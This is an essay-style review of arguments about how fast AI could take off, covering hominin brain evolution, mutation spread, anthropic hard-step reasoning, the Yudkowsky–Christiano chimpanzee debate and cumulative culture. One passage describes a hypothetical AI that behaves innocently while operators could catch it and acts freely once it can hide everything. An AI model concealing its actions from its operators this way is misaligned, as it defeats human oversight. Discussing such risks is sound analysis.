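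Neuron counts support the description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving it into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion. In primates the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass, whereas in rodents larger brains are less densely packed. A human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But the total number of neurons is not a good measure of intelligence across species. African elephants have around 250 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and an elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as a human's.

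Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, a small difference compared with the difference in what the two species have achieved. This supports Yudkowsky's view that each step up in intelligence does not need an exponentially larger brain, since hominins did not need brains a hundred times the size. He is cautious about concluding more. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with IQ among living people, and some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average without being superintelligent. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he infers that selection for size has not been strong in recent times. He allows that the fitness returns on thinking may have levelled off, and says he knows relatively little about brain size as a kind of investment.

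### How quickly brains grew

If *Homo erectus* is an arbitrary dividing line, the intervals before and after it, about 3.2 and 1.8 million years, are weak evidence about pace. Yudkowsky therefore adds that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all appear to have advanced at a steady or somewhat increasing rate.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) have since provided better evidence in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, which uses brain size estimates for 285 fossil individuals spanning about seven million years. The fossils' dates, species and body weights are often uncertain (184 had no weight estimate), so the team ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. They found that brains grew relative to body size over time within individual species. Differences in brain size between species were associated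 with body weight, not with when the species lived. Brains grew faster in later lineages, and fastest in Neanderthals.

An earlier fossil study, *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, also found that brain size rose gradually. Between 64 and 88 per cent of the increase took place within lineages, depending on how finely one divides the fossils into species. The rest came about as larger-brained species of *Homo* appeared and smaller-brained hominins disappeared.

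Growth showed no sign of slowing as brains got larger, so Yudkowsky was right about the shape of the curve, at least for brain size. But brain size is not intelligence, and the new analysis counts against the idea that selection was steady. Püschel and colleagues argue that no single constant pressure drove the growth, and Püschel told Big Think that selection had differed in intensity and duration between lineages. The team considers the acceleration consistent with a feedback loop in which larger brains went together with more complex social life, culture, technology or language, which in turn favored larger brains.

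If selection for intelligence strengthened in proportion to time, total selection would have grown with the square of time. If intelligence rose in a straight line over the same period, it would then be proportional to the square root of total selection. With returns this weak, a self-improving mind does not accelerate. A fossil record with no slowdown is therefore compatible with returns too weak for an intelligence explosion.

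Yudkowsky acknowledges part of this difficulty. He describes the selection pressure as steady when he summarizes the argument, but in his detailed discussion he says that selection on hominin brains almost certainly increased, possibly by a lot, as more of the competition between hominins came to depend on thinking. He accepts that returns on total selection must therefore have been lower than returns on elapsed time, but he still thinks, based on population genetics, that they did not diminish much.

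### What the spread of mutations can bound

A new mutation that raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the probability is about 6 per cent, so chance eliminates about 94 per cent of such mutations. The rest take about 875 generations (2 × 13.12 / 0.03) to spread, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation.

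If the advantage is ten times smaller, the mutation is ten times less likely to spread and takes ten times as long, about 220,000 years. If it is a hundred times smaller, at 0.03 per cent, the mutation has a 0.06 per cent chance of spreading and takes 2.2 million years, longer than the time from *Homo erectus* to the present. Yudkowsky concludes that the advantage per mutation cannot have fallen very far while hominin brains were improving, or evolution would have nearly stopped. He applies the same reasoning to a report that human genetic change had become a hundred times faster since farming began, because faster change allows more mutations but each must still have given a worthwhile advantage.

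The calculation puts a lower limit on gains in fitness, but the argument requires a lower limit on gains in intelligence. If the cleverest of ten rivals has most of the children, a mutation that puts its bearer slightly ahead brings nearly the same reward as one that puts its bearer far ahead. The intelligence gained per mutation could then shrink tenfold without changing s. Yudkowsky concedes this for runaway sexual selection, where everybody wants the partner who seems even slightly smarter, and says we should discount the evidence to the extent that this happened. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better. Yudkowsky thinks that inferring diminishing returns in this way takes a "baroque" reading of the evidence. But any contest for rank, food or allies has the same structure, and social competition is one of the standard explanations for why hominin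 brains grew.

The formulas also leave out how often useful mutations arise. Improvements to the brain might have become rarer without becoming smaller, and a stronger reward for thinking could have hidden this by helping more of them spread. A trait such as brain size also doesn't have to change one mutation at a time. It depends on a very large number of genetic variants, and selection can raise the average by making many of them slightly more common, without any one spreading to the whole population. In that case, the limit on s is much less strict.

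Yudkowsky's remaining evidence is that hominins had no competitors. If each advance is harder than the one before, those behind should catch up with the leader. He reasons that, in that case, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a protolanguage of their own while hominins were slowly turning a simple protolanguage into a language with full grammar. By contrast, he says, millions of species use poison and none has monopolised it.

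Chimpanzees would catch up only if selection were pushing them the same way, which is a separate question. Other hominins also existed until fairly recently. Neanderthal brain size was increasing faster than that of any other species in the analysis by Püschel and colleagues, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction. If a species that reaches a high level of intelligence tends to eliminate its nearest rivals, its descendants will have no close competitors, whatever the returns on intelligence were. Neanderthals inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with modern humans, so they had little catching up to do and do not refute Yudkowsky. But their existence makes the present gap between humans and other species a poor measure of how hard the last steps were.

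### Lockpickers and hard steps

All of this assumes that evolution on Earth is a fair sample of what evolution can do, which may not be true. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare a universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. In both, every civilisation that asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers.

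Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. That favours tails by a hundred to one before you learn about your room, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

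The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling an empirical matter this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to examine the details of the evolutionary record. The dispute is unresolved. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes using both the fact that a reasoner with exactly these memories exists and the fact that this reasoner is the one "selected" from all observers. The first fact makes large populations more likely and the second makes them less likely, so the method doesn't automatically support a universe with many observers.

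Some writers deny that there is a selection effect. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's argument about the origin of life. Before life began, nothing distinguished Earth from other planets like it, so Whitmire treats Earth as a representative example and the appearance of life there as ordinary evidence. This would be correct if somebody had picked Earth in advance. But we study Earth because we live on it, and we could not have lived on a planet where life never began.

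Abilities that evolved more than once remain useful evidence despite the selection effect. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows, elephants and apes all descend from it, and they separately evolved complex learning and tool use. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution can produce brains like these from simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck. They add that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that cannot be extended to the human level, which has evolved only once on Earth.

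Timing provides another clue, which Yudkowsky explains with an analogy to lockpicking. Many people each have five hours to open five locks in order. Each lock takes longer than five hours on average, some ten hours and some a hundred, so only a few people succeed, by luck. Those few spend about as long, on average, on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one, because over a period much shorter than a lock's average time, the lock is about equally likely to open at any moment. A lock's difficulty affects how many people succeed, but has almost no effect on when the successful ones open it. In a successful run, the locks open at times scattered evenly across the five hours.

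The physicist Brandon Carter applied this kind of reasoning to evolution in 1983. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to t^n, and on the rare planets where they are all completed, the steps should be about as far apart as the last one is from the end of the habitable period. Earth is 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. That share falls as the number of steps rises, so there cannot plausibly have been hundreds.

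Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for even one hard step, and that natural selection therefore had "smooth sailing" from chimpanzee-like intelligence to ours.

Only the weaker claim follows. Two hard steps would almost never fall within six million years of each other, but the final one always comes shortly before observers appear if only easy steps remain after it. The short interval would rule out a hard step that no lineage could attempt until something like *Australopithecus* existed, since we would then expect to find such creatures stuck for hundreds of millions of years, but it would not rule out a step that many lineages of social animals had long been in a position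 to take and that hominins happened to take. Carter's original list of hard steps had just two entries, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, they argue, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two must become established together. Based on models of signalling games, they suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't include an estimate of how long such a transition should take to occur. But if it is right, the luck that Yudkowsky places before *Australopithecus* could instead fall within the period he uses to measure returns on intelligence.

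In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) make the most thorough challenge to hard steps, proposing that there may not have been any. An event can look unique because the other examples died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or because the first species to succeed occupied the niche and kept others from following. They also explain our late arrival by the state of the planet. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed.

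If we count from that point and assume another billion habitable years, humans appeared after about 29 per cent of the available time. That is not suspiciously close to the end, so Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is improbable largely disappears. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and their alternative requires that the rise of oxygen was likely. The beginning of life may not have been a hard step either. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) uses the early date of life's origin to calculate odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, though Brewer and colleagues argue that the early date does not rule out life being rare.

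### From evolution's difficulty to engineers' difficulty

Knowing exactly how hard it was for natural selection to produce intelligence would not settle how hard it is for people to build AI. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each stage easier than evolution did. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because selection cannot work towards a design that is useful only when complete, whereas engineers can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. Evolution's lead of hundreds of millions of years is also less daunting when a single modest improvement takes 875 generations to spread.

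He then says he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans, and the two species share nearly all of their brain structures. Anyone who could build the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest should not have much trouble with the small part that remains.

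But the relative sizes of two stretches can change even if both get easier. Engineers might find the first much easier than evolution did and the second only slightly easier, so that both take about eighty years. Yudkowsky recognises this but considers it improbable, because it requires a particular irregularity for which there is no evidence. He also notes that engineers might match what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like a *Homo erectus*, just as they wrote programs that beat people at chess by methods that were useless for anything else. This would not be strange for engineers who do not copy the brain, because abilities need not become easy to engineer in the order in which they evolved.

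Shulman and Bostrom treat the step from what evolution did to what engineers can do as a separate premise that needs support from outside the evolutionary record. They consider repeating evolution on a computer to avoid relying on the engineers' skill. By their estimate, simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, compared with 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of the time. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution had to produce, such as immune systems and digestion, and could select for intelligence directly. Nobody knows whether this would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, and without a better estimate the argument still depends on the engineers' skill.

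The comparison would be weaker still if intelligence required hard steps, so that evolution produced it on only one planet in an enormous number. Its success on Earth would then show that a design for intelligence exists, but not that anyone could find it with reasonable effort. Yudkowsky replies that evolution is such a poor designer that anything it eventually managed cannot be very hard in an absolute sense. That does not follow if evolution needed 10^100 attempts, which is his own example. His better reply is that engineers have working brains to study, and if they got stuck below the level of a mouse, they could take a mouse apart to see how it works.

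None of this extends beyond the human level. To go further, Yudkowsky relies on evidence that human brains are far from the best possible design (most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads) and on the lack of any known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the point humans reached. These points make a barrier just above human intelligence unlikely. They are a much weaker guide to how difficult the next improvement would be for a mind already far above that level, and an intelligence explosion would require many such improvements.

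## The gap between chimpanzees and humans, and what evolution was selecting for

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six or seven million years ago. Humans have since built cities and nuclear power stations, and they now decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live. Natural selection works by small steps and had little time here, so the two species' brains probably differ only modestly. People who expect a sudden takeoff conclude that a modest change in a mind can bring an enormous change in power. On this view, AI might go from a useful toy to something overwhelming after an improvement that seemed no larger than earlier ones.

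This argument uses the hominin record differently from Yudkowsky's argument about diminishing returns. It concerns what intelligence can do once it exists, and it would still have force even if each step up in intelligence had been harder than the last.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander roughly maps the timeline of evolution onto that of AI research. If the evolution of animal minds began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, because nothing connects the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research. His more interesting point is that the number of neurons grew by a similar factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships.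 If AI follows this pattern, developers could enlarge their systems by the same factor every few years, see ordinary gains most times, and once get a system that conquers the world.

### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason is that slightly worse versions of a technology are easier to build and so come first, and an AI slightly worse than an overwhelming one would have nearly as large an effect. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are slightly worse than humans but have had almost no effect on the world. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano considered this the best argument against his view. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes his reply to it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

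Christiano replies that natural selection has hardly acted on chimpanzees' ability to design machines, do science or build up a body of knowledge, because they can find food and raise young without doing any of these. These abilities overlap a little with the ones chimpanzees do need, which is why humans could evolve at all. But an ability that selection has hardly acted on can probably still be improved easily, so he finds it unsurprising that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at technology.

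Selection can also begin to favor a neglected ability quite suddenly, because a skill that brought no extra offspring may begin to bring many as an animal and its surroundings change. Selection cannot plan ahead for this. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, whereas much of the advantage of human intelligence goes to groups. In Christiano's view, evolution was selecting for something very different from humanity's ability to dominate the world.

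An invented example shows how a by-product can jump while the trait under selection rises smoothly. A lineage's general brainpower rises by one unit per period because it helps the animals survive. Their technical ability equals their brainpower multiplied by the share of it that their wiring lets them apply to technology. For nine periods technology brings no extra offspring, and the share stays at 1 per cent. In the tenth period technology begins to bring extra offspring, and the share rises to 100 per cent. The last column is for a second lineage, whose breeder selected for technical ability from the start.

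| Period | General brainpower | Technical ability as a by-product | Technical ability under the breeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Between periods 9 and 10, brainpower rises by 11 per cent and technical ability in the wild lineage rises 111-fold. The breeder's animals show no such jump, and in period 9 they already have 90 per cent of their final ability. The jump in the wild lineage therefore doesn't show that minds change dramatically when brainpower reaches ten, though somebody who measured only technical ability would think so.

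Christiano expects AI developers to behave like the breeder. They want useful systems at every stage, so they should make the easy improvements early, and usefulness should grow fairly steadily. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would then look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought that if such a system had appeared in 2018, it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Alexander compares evolution to a company that spends years designing brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from near zero to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would not have waited so long.

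Christiano adds that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the chimpanzee case. Let s be the probability that evolution's neglect of technology would produce a gap this large even if intelligence improves smoothly. The gap is then at most 1/s times as likely if intelligence improves in jumps as if it improves smoothly. If s is one half, the gap can at most double the odds of jumps, so someone who initially gave jumps a 25 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 3) should end no higher than 40 per cent (2 to 3). If s is one twentieth, the same person could reach 87 per cent.

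Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability. That is a fair general warning, but it is plausible that selection did not reward apes for science. It is less certain that this lack of selection explains so large a gap, which depends on how well the missing abilities would have worked in a smaller brain.

### Yudkowsky's case for generality

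In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. To build a nuclear power station, an animal must master chemistry, metallurgy and much else that its ancestors never encountered, and natural selection would never have trained a species in each subject separately. In his view, humans managed it because brains that had evolved for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans also worked for nuclear physics.

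He granted that generality should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it, as they already were with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. He considered both more general than an animal at a similar stage of development, but in a shallow way, because they had memorised simple patterns from far more data than any animal sees.

Selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. If adding a few genes to an ape let it master so many subjects at once, he thought, then small changes in a mind's design can have huge effects on its generality, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers might come across such a change before weaker systems have had time to transform the economy.

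But Christiano's reply also assumes a small change with a huge effect. In the invented example, that change is the rewiring in period 10, and the important question is whether it would have worked in period 1. If it works in small brains, developers who want it can have it early, starting with a weak general system that improves along with everything else. If it needs a brain nearly as good as ours, even the breeder sees a jump. The small number of genes that differ between apes and humans fits both possibilities.

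Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that AI would become general while it was still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denied that a slow takeoff follows. Christiano needs an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, and he needs those four years to pass before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself without limit. A newly general AI might get a hundred times more computing power soon after its developers notice what they have. It might also be far better than any early hominin at subjects with large datasets, such as programming. Yudkowsky is right that Christiano has to argue separately for the four years. The length of that interval depends on how fast developers can add computing power and how much the added power improves the AI, and the comparison with apes provides no evidence about either.

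He also disputed the premise that a slightly worse system has a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans, he said, and nowhere near 10 per cent of their impact on the environment. No other primate can learn to drive a car with even ten times the accident rate of a human driver, although driving is mostly seeing and steering. He asked which earlier cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Bitcoin is weak evidence of how common such cases are, though, because people remember it partly for having no close predecessor. Christiano replied that individual projects improve suddenly all the time, but that the best systems in a crowded field rarely do, because the people working on them have already made the easy improvements.

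Christiano said that culture must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. He likewise expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as quickly as they were, and he thought it would then need roughly a year to double its impact. Yudkowsky asked when in history hominin intelligence had been "exactly as fast as evolutionary optimization".

Nobody has a scale that would answer this. Christiano can show without one that a faster process must catch up before it pulls ahead, but he needs more to show that catching up would take long enough for anyone to notice. His figure of a year comes from the current pace of AI research. Yudkowsky got a much shorter interval from human history. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards,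 and he converted this into perhaps a month for AI. That conversion relies on the same mismatched timescales as Alexander's timetable.

### Whether apes could have had culture sooner

Ngo's essay divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent, though he found it very hard to make either precise.

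Chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as recognising faces, but they seriously lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Ngo gave a 45 per cent probability that the main reason is the one Christiano gives, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language faces obstacles to evolving, because a speaker needs a listener and the listener risks being deceived. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and it evolved anyway, probably starting among relatives. If simple forms of culture would have been even more valuable to chimpanzees than altruism, it is odd that they never appeared. Ngo still thought Christiano's explanation was the most likely of those he considered, because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

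He put 40 per cent on the possibility that advanced cultural skills are not very useful until an animal's other abilities are near the human level. One reason to think so is that learners make copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong, or about twenty at 95 per cent. He put the remaining 15 per cent on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities. Human infants' talent for learning language, for example, may depend on general abilities that took much longer to evolve. In either case, and the two total 55 per cent, a breeder who wanted culture from the beginning would still have seen an abrupt rise in ability once the other skills were in place.

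In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans could not have evolved otherwise. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years. As a clearer test, he proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did, provided the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as ours.

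Shah's illustration was a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it unusually fast. The physicist's skill in algebra jumps, although their skill in physics does not. It would be strange to say the physicist had previously overlooked algebra, because learning it was never the aim. Shah said that evolution likewise did not overlook culture, because it was selecting for reproductive fitness.

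Ngo answered that culture eventually proved very good for fitness, so one could equally say that evolution was selecting for fitness but doing it badly. Shah agreed that this was not wrong but thought it misleading, because evolution is more short-sighted than developers are. If a monkey born with slightly more culture than its neighbours has no more offspring than they do, selection does not favour the difference, even if it might have greatly helped the species a million years later. People may be poor long-term planners in absolute terms, but they are far better at it than natural selection. Developers can keep a feature that makes a system more useful and can plan for gains some years away.

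Another commenter noticed that Ngo's probabilities seemed to require a bigger change of mind than the small one he had reported. If Christiano's reply needs both claims and they are independent, its probability of success is only 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. Ngo answered that he was several steps into a chain of arguments, and that with each step he became less confident that he was still asking the right question. His caution was sensible, because it isn't even clear whether the first claim favours a sudden takeoff or counts against one. Shah thought it favoured one, since developers are more likely to stumble on a simple change than on a complicated one. But a change's simplicity matters less than whether it is useful before everything else is in place.

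### What AI developers might miss

Even if evolution neglected an easy improvement, AI developers could neglect one too. For example, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen an animal learn from others would not have predicted that culture could do so much for chimpanzees.

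He expects late discoveries to matter more in AI than in most technologies, because computing power keeps getting cheaper while an idea remains undiscovered. Suppose that a system's ability equals its computing power, and that an idea multiplies it by ten. The idea raises ability from 1 to 10 if it is found when computing power is 1, but from 100 to 1,000 if it is found when computing power is 100. If the idea instead adds a fixed 10 units, growth in computing power soon makes it unimportant. Ngo thought that AI had been closer to the second case when programmers wrote their knowledge of each subject into the system, and was moving towards the first. Shah found it strange that clumsier developers would produce more sudden progress, since the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons came from a deep insight. But a field may both need a deep insight and be late in finding it.

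Ngo is also concerned that developers choose a target but leave most of the design to an automatic training process, whose results they understand poorly. They might therefore fail to get the abilities they want, a problem he calls capabilities misspecification. A company that wants an AI scientist but has no good way to score scientific judgement may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The valuable ability would then be a by-product of training, much as it was of evolution. Christiano accepts that individual models often change abruptly during training as the benefit of different skills shifts, but says that nothing similar happens to the field as a whole.

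The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also doubts that developers will optimise for intelligence directly, since they have mostly used narrow substitutes for it. It mainly argues from the fact that evolution and the usual methods of training neural networks both make small moves towards whatever scores better. If small moves produced a large change in ability, there must be steep places in the space of possible minds, and a process that follows the steepest direction is more likely to find them than one that wanders. A commenter replied that evolution had been wandering with respect to intelligence until very recently, and that once selection favoured intelligence, progress may have been continuous and merely fast by evolutionary standards. The commenter concluded that evolution provides little evidence about AI either way.

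The doubt about narrow substitutes weakens Christiano's argument less than it seems to, because he claims that developers will optimise for usefulness, which customers can judge without any theory of intelligence. Ngo himself gives a reason in a footnote to expect usefulness to grow smoothly. An animal has to be well rounded to survive, but an AI that does only part of a job well can still be valuable because people can do the rest.

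But Christiano also says that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly, and this applies to AI as well. Usefulness to customers could rise smoothly while some ability they never pay for improves suddenly. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it is free to act, so an improvement of perhaps a few per cent in the underlying skill would completely change its behaviour.

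### Systems just below human level

Christiano predicted that in any given field AI would gradually become more useful until it matched and then exceeded human output, and that it would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected coding assistants to start out bad, improve in small steps, and greatly speed up programming before any AI was powerful enough to end the world. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's newly released program for writing code, would quickly reach revenue of something under $10 million a year and then double annually. He expected investment to grow into the trillions of dollars. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe.

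Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone, quite possibly within seconds. He thought weaker systems might be impressive without changing the economy much, because regulation and bureaucracy cause most of the delay. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He thought the decisive system would be the first to reach "the real core of generality" or to improve itself with a multiplication factor above 1, and that it might be a strange prototype on the edge of the field. He made no firm prediction about Codex, saying he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

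Christiano complained that a theory like this predicts "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", and that Yudkowsky should not claim credit for past surprises he had not forecast. Alexander similarly notes that both theories predict steady growth until the day one of them predicts disaster. They differ on a few earlier events. Yudkowsky told Christiano that trillions of dollars of investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Later in the conversation, however, he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into AI research and the fatal prototype might still appear separately from that work. Heavy investment would therefore support Christiano's account of the years before human-level AI, but it couldn't rule out a sudden end.

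Christiano thought he could well be wrong. In a comment on a later part of their 2021 discussions, he put about 30 per cent on a takeoff that is fast by his own test, and 10 to 20 per cent on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Ngo thought both men's forecasts were much faster than any mainstream view, so it was more useful to compare them with forecasts like Hanson's. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight, and he noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to it despite objecting to arguments by analogy.

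## Cumulative culture and the transfer of learning between generations

Christiano and Ngo both treat culture as something that apes' brains did not acquire. Many anthropologists go further and attribute most of human success to culture. They argue that people dominate the planet because they copy, store and improve one another's knowledge, and that a human brain is not much use without that shared knowledge. Cumulative culture is their term for knowledge that people have improved over so many generations that no one could have invented it alone.

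If the gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects what brains achieve together, it is poor evidence about what a somewhat better brain could do by itself. It would then matter a great deal whether AI has yet to make the transition to cumulative culture or already made it when developers first trained a model on human writing.

### What people cannot work out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of capable people who lacked local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They began eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people ate, but didn't follow the full Yandruwandha method of preparing it. They wasted away while eating large amounts of it, probably because badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King went to live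 with the Yandruwandha and survived.

A group can also lose knowledge it has long depended on. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the oldest Polar Inuit, who lived in north-west Greenland. The survivors had the same brains as before, but they did not know how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

Henrich gives the example of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate poisoning, so a sensible person who experimented would drop the other steps and fall ill years later. People who follow the tradition without knowing the reason do better. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the full method, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there.

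In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people in chains of five took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person saw the last settings the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve.

In all of these cases, the culture varies but the kind of brain stays the same. They are good evidence that human brains achieve little without inherited knowledge, but they don't show what another species would do with that knowledge. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were exposed to it for years and picked up very little.

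Direct comparisons suggest where the difference lies. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following somebody's gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. (The testers were all human, which probably helped the children.)

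In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups would build on their own discoveries. They used a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order, each giving a better reward than the last. After thirty hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. Children aged three and four had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. Most of the successful children had help from others, who showed or told them what to do or shared their rewards.

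Two experiments from 2024 are strong evidence against a view many researchers held, that apes copy only what they could have invented themselves. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get a peanut, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

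In a similar experiment by Alice Bridges and colleagues, bumblebees had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one to reach sugar water. Bees left alone with the box failed to solve it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without a reward for the first step.

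Chimpanzees and even bees can learn a skill that they do not invent alone, which is one requirement for cumulative culture. But humans invented the skill in both experiments, and neither experiment tested whether the learners would improve it. Humans may differ from other animals mainly in how much knowledge is kept each time it is passed on and how often someone adds to it.

### Whether the gain is repeatable

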